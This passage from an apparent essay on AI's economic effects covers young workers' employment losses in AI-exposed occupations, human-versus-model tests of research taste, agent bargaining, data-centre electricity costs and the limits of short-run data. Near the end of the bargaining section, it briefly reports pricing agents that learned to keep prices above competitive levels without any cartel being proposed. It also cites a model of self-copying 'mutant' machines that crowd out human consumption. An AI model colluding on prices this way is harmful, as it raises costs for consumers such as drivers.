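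Overall employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, and even the most exposed group grew by 4 percent. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. If the exposed young workers had kept pace, there would be 110 of them for every 100 in 2022, but there are only 89. The shortfall is therefore

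1 − 89/110 = 19 percent

By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. Most of the gap for young workers comes from employers hiring fewer of them, as in the Burning Glass report, and few young workers lost a job they already had.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared employment with records of what people ask the AI model Claude to do. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where users tend to hand whole tasks to the model. In occupations where users tend to get help with their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This may be because AI is better at knowledge that people have written down, which is most of what a new graduate brings, than at what people learn on the job. If so, AI displaces beginners while complementing the colleagues who would have trained them.

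Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. McKinsey Quarterly cites economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who attribute much of the rise in young graduates' unemployment to remote work, which makes beginners harder to train. But the gap between exposed and less exposed young workers remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for remote work or interest rates, or leave out technology companies. None of these other explanations easily accounts for why the losses are concentrated where people use AI to replace tasks. AI is probably part of the cause, but nobody yet knows how large a part.

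Employers have so far adjusted by hiring less, while base pay has hardly changed. This differs from the theories in which wages fall towards the cost of compute, although a graduate who can't find a first job in her field may earn less elsewhere.

A forest of healthy old trees with no seedlings can look stable for decades, and an occupation can do the same. If a career lasts 40 years, beginners replace about 2.5 percent of the workforce each year. If 19 percent of those beginners never arrive, the occupation shrinks by

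0.19 × 2.5 percent = 0.475 percent

a year, or less than 5 percent in a decade. Ordinary economic growth could easily hide such a decline. The larger problem would come later, when the experienced workers retired and few people had had the chance to learn what they knew.

### Designing experiments and judging ideas

Employment figures show what companies have done with AI, usually months or years after it became possible. Direct comparisons between people and models give an earlier indication of where people still have an advantage. Two tests from 2026 measured what researchers call taste, the ability to recognize which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, and got opposite results.

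In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave human experts and AI models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The expert or model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI agent wrote all the code so that programming skill would not affect the result. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on an H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt, so it would need about ten hours of computing to reach a score that took the person 23. Its runs also cost roughly a thirtieth as much as the experts' did on average.

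The result is less decisive than a win over 24 experts suggests, because the experts were spread over eight tasks and the model faced the best of only about three people on each. The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. By this measure, the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has improved steadily, doubling every 14.6 months. Models may be improving faster at reaching a good answer quickly than at finding a very good one.

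*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models judge research ideas before anyone tries them. Experienced AI safety researchers scored proposals written by a model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals on which a researcher had a strong preference. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. *TASTE* estimates that another researcher would pick it 77 percent of the time.

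This human advantage is real but narrow. With so few pairs, the model's score is uncertain by plus or minus about ten percentage points. The researchers agreed only 53 percent of the time before they talked, and the study kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. The test also treats the researchers' opinion as the right answer. If a model chose a proposal based on something they had missed, it would lose a point, so such a test can't show when models become better judges than people.

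The two results are compatible because a model that designs a poor experiment finds out within hours and can try another, while a poor research plan may take a year to fail. In a discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one of its creators doubts that training a model on one hard-to-check task would easily improve its judgment on others. If they are right, that would help people keep this advantage for longer.

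For now, the combination favours an arrangement in which people and models complement each other, with people choosing the projects and models carrying them out. It could also make researchers with good judgement more valuable, since cheap experiments are worth more to someone who knows which to run. But if one researcher can choose projects for a hundred agents, far fewer researchers will be needed than if people also did the experiments.

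### What does a weaker negotiator lose?

People who still have something to sell may get less for it if the other side has a better AI agent. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite experiments by Zhu and colleagues that found "large disparities" in the deals that different AI agents obtained. They also cite Deng and colleagues, who found that language models bargain broadly as a standard economic theory (Rubinstein, 1982) predicts. That theory gives an idea of how large the disparities could become.

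In Rubinstein's model, two sides take turns proposing how to divide the gain from a deal, and each round of delay makes the deal worth less to them. Let d be the fraction of its value that a deal keeps after one round, which is higher for a more patient negotiator. The side that makes the first offer gets

(1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂)

where d₁ is its own patience and d₂ is the other side's. If both have a d of 0.99, they split the gain almost equally. Now suppose that a freelancer who has rent to pay loses 5 percent of the deal's value with each round, while a company's agent loses only 1 percent. Even if she makes the first offer, she gets

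(1 − 0.99)/(1 − 0.95 × 0.99) = 17 percent

of the gain, and the company gets the other 83 percent. The difference comes from patience, since both sides in the model reason perfectly. An agent that also reasoned better might do better still.

She could send an agent of her own. Hadfield and Koh point out that people have long gained an advantage by hiring a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than they are, and that an AI agent's preferences are much easier to choose than a lawyer's. But they warn of a race to the bottom if both sides do this. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100 for something that costs the seller $60 to provide, so a deal creates a $40 gain. If only the seller's agent insists on at least $28 of it, the buyer will probably accept the remaining $12. If both agents insist on $28, there is no deal and neither side gains anything.

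Unequal bargaining differs from both displacement and complementarity. The freelancer still gains from the deal, and the money she misses out on goes to a company with human owners, so it threatens people's living standards more than their survival. It matters most to people who can't wait for a better offer, since those who can walk away don't need an especially capable agent. The economist Gene Sperling, whom Irwin and Brown quote, argues for keeping employment high partly because workers with several offers can demand better pay.

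Sometimes the people who lose out are not part of the negotiation. Hadfield and Koh describe experiments in which independent pricing agents learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and they cite evidence of the same effect at German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. Drivers can end up paying more wherever they go without any station owner proposing a cartel.

### Electricity bills and farmland

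Data centres and households compete most directly for electricity. PJM, which runs the grid for about 65 million people in the eastern United States, holds auctions to pay power stations for being available when demand is highest. The auction for the year from June 2025 cost $14.7 billion, compared with $2.2 billion for the year before. PJM's independent market monitor recalculated the result without existing and planned data centres and found that the cost would have been $9.3 billion lower. That is about $143 per person in the region, though businesses pay part of it. In the next auction, the price rose to a cap.

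This is the clearest sign so far of the overlap that ecologists measure, because people pay more for a necessity without having bought or sold anything involving AI. But new demand doesn't always raise bills. Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found in 2025 that American states with faster growth in electricity use tended to have smaller price increases over the previous five years. Much of a grid's cost is fixed. If customers share $1 billion of fixed costs over 10 billion kilowatt-hours, they pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre then adds 2 billion kilowatt-hours and the grid has room for them, everyone pays 8.3 cents. But if the grid has to spend another $300 million on lines and power stations, everyone pays 10.8 cents. Data centres can therefore lower household bills when a grid has spare capacity and raise them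 when it doesn't, and a region can run out of spare capacity as more are built.

The effect on land is much smaller and more local. Developers in northern Virginia have paid more than $2 million an acre for data centre sites, a price no farmer there can match. American farmland sells for about $4,000 an acre on average. But even a thousand sites the size of Meta's giant Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, which occupies about 2,250 acres of former farmland, would cover only about a quarter of one percent of the country's farmland. So far, AI's use of land shows neither displacement nor complementarity at the national level.

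A broader measure is how much of the economy's output goes into machines. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which AI can produce either goods for people or copies of itself. Some machines, called "mutants", tend to copy themselves faster than others. If buyers can't tell them from normal machines, the mutants spread until AI produces only more AI and people consume nothing. Korinek's model ends similarly if people own none of the scarce resources. Goldman estimates that yearly American investment in AI hardware has risen by $697 billion since 2022, an increase equal to 2.1 percent of national output. In practice, though, people order the machines because they expect to sell services to other people. It would be more worrying if the investment kept growing while those sales did not.

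### Why can't a few years of data settle the question?

Lichtenberg reports that 25 percent of American workplaces use AI and about 28 percent expect to within six months. Many of those using it have probably given it only a few tasks, so today's employment figures reflect a small part of what current models could do. In August, Goldman's researchers described AI's effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", according to Wilkins, but by late October Goldman warned in a memo that they had reached finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

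The small number of layoffs so far may also mislead, because companies have usually saved automation layoffs for recessions, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The United States has not had a recession since agents became capable, so the low number may mainly reflect a growing economy. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* reports that Goldman expects employers to keep hiring and dismissing few people for another year (Lichtenberg, 2026). The next recession will be a better test, especially of whether companies rehire people afterwards. Those who lose their jobs may take a long time to recover. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* reports that workers aged 35 and over suffer most and take about five weeks longer to find a job (Lichtenberg, 2026).

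These trends cover a short period and could change. In their summary of the payroll study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they don't know whether the patterns will accelerate, stabilize or reverse. If the gap for young workers kept widening by four or five percentage points a year, it would reach 50 percent in the early 2030s. It could also close if companies ran short of experienced staff and began training beginners again.

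Even perfect data on these years would not show what happens to people once they are rare in the economy, which matters most for stable coexistence. People still do most of the work, own the agents and elect the governments that regulate them. Red squirrels were also still common in England in the first years after grey squirrels arrived, though greys later replaced them in most of the country. The closest thing to an invasion test would be an occupation in which agents already do nearly all the work. Growing demand for the few people left in it would be evidence of a lasting niche, while a continued fall in their numbers would be evidence against one, at least for that kind of work.
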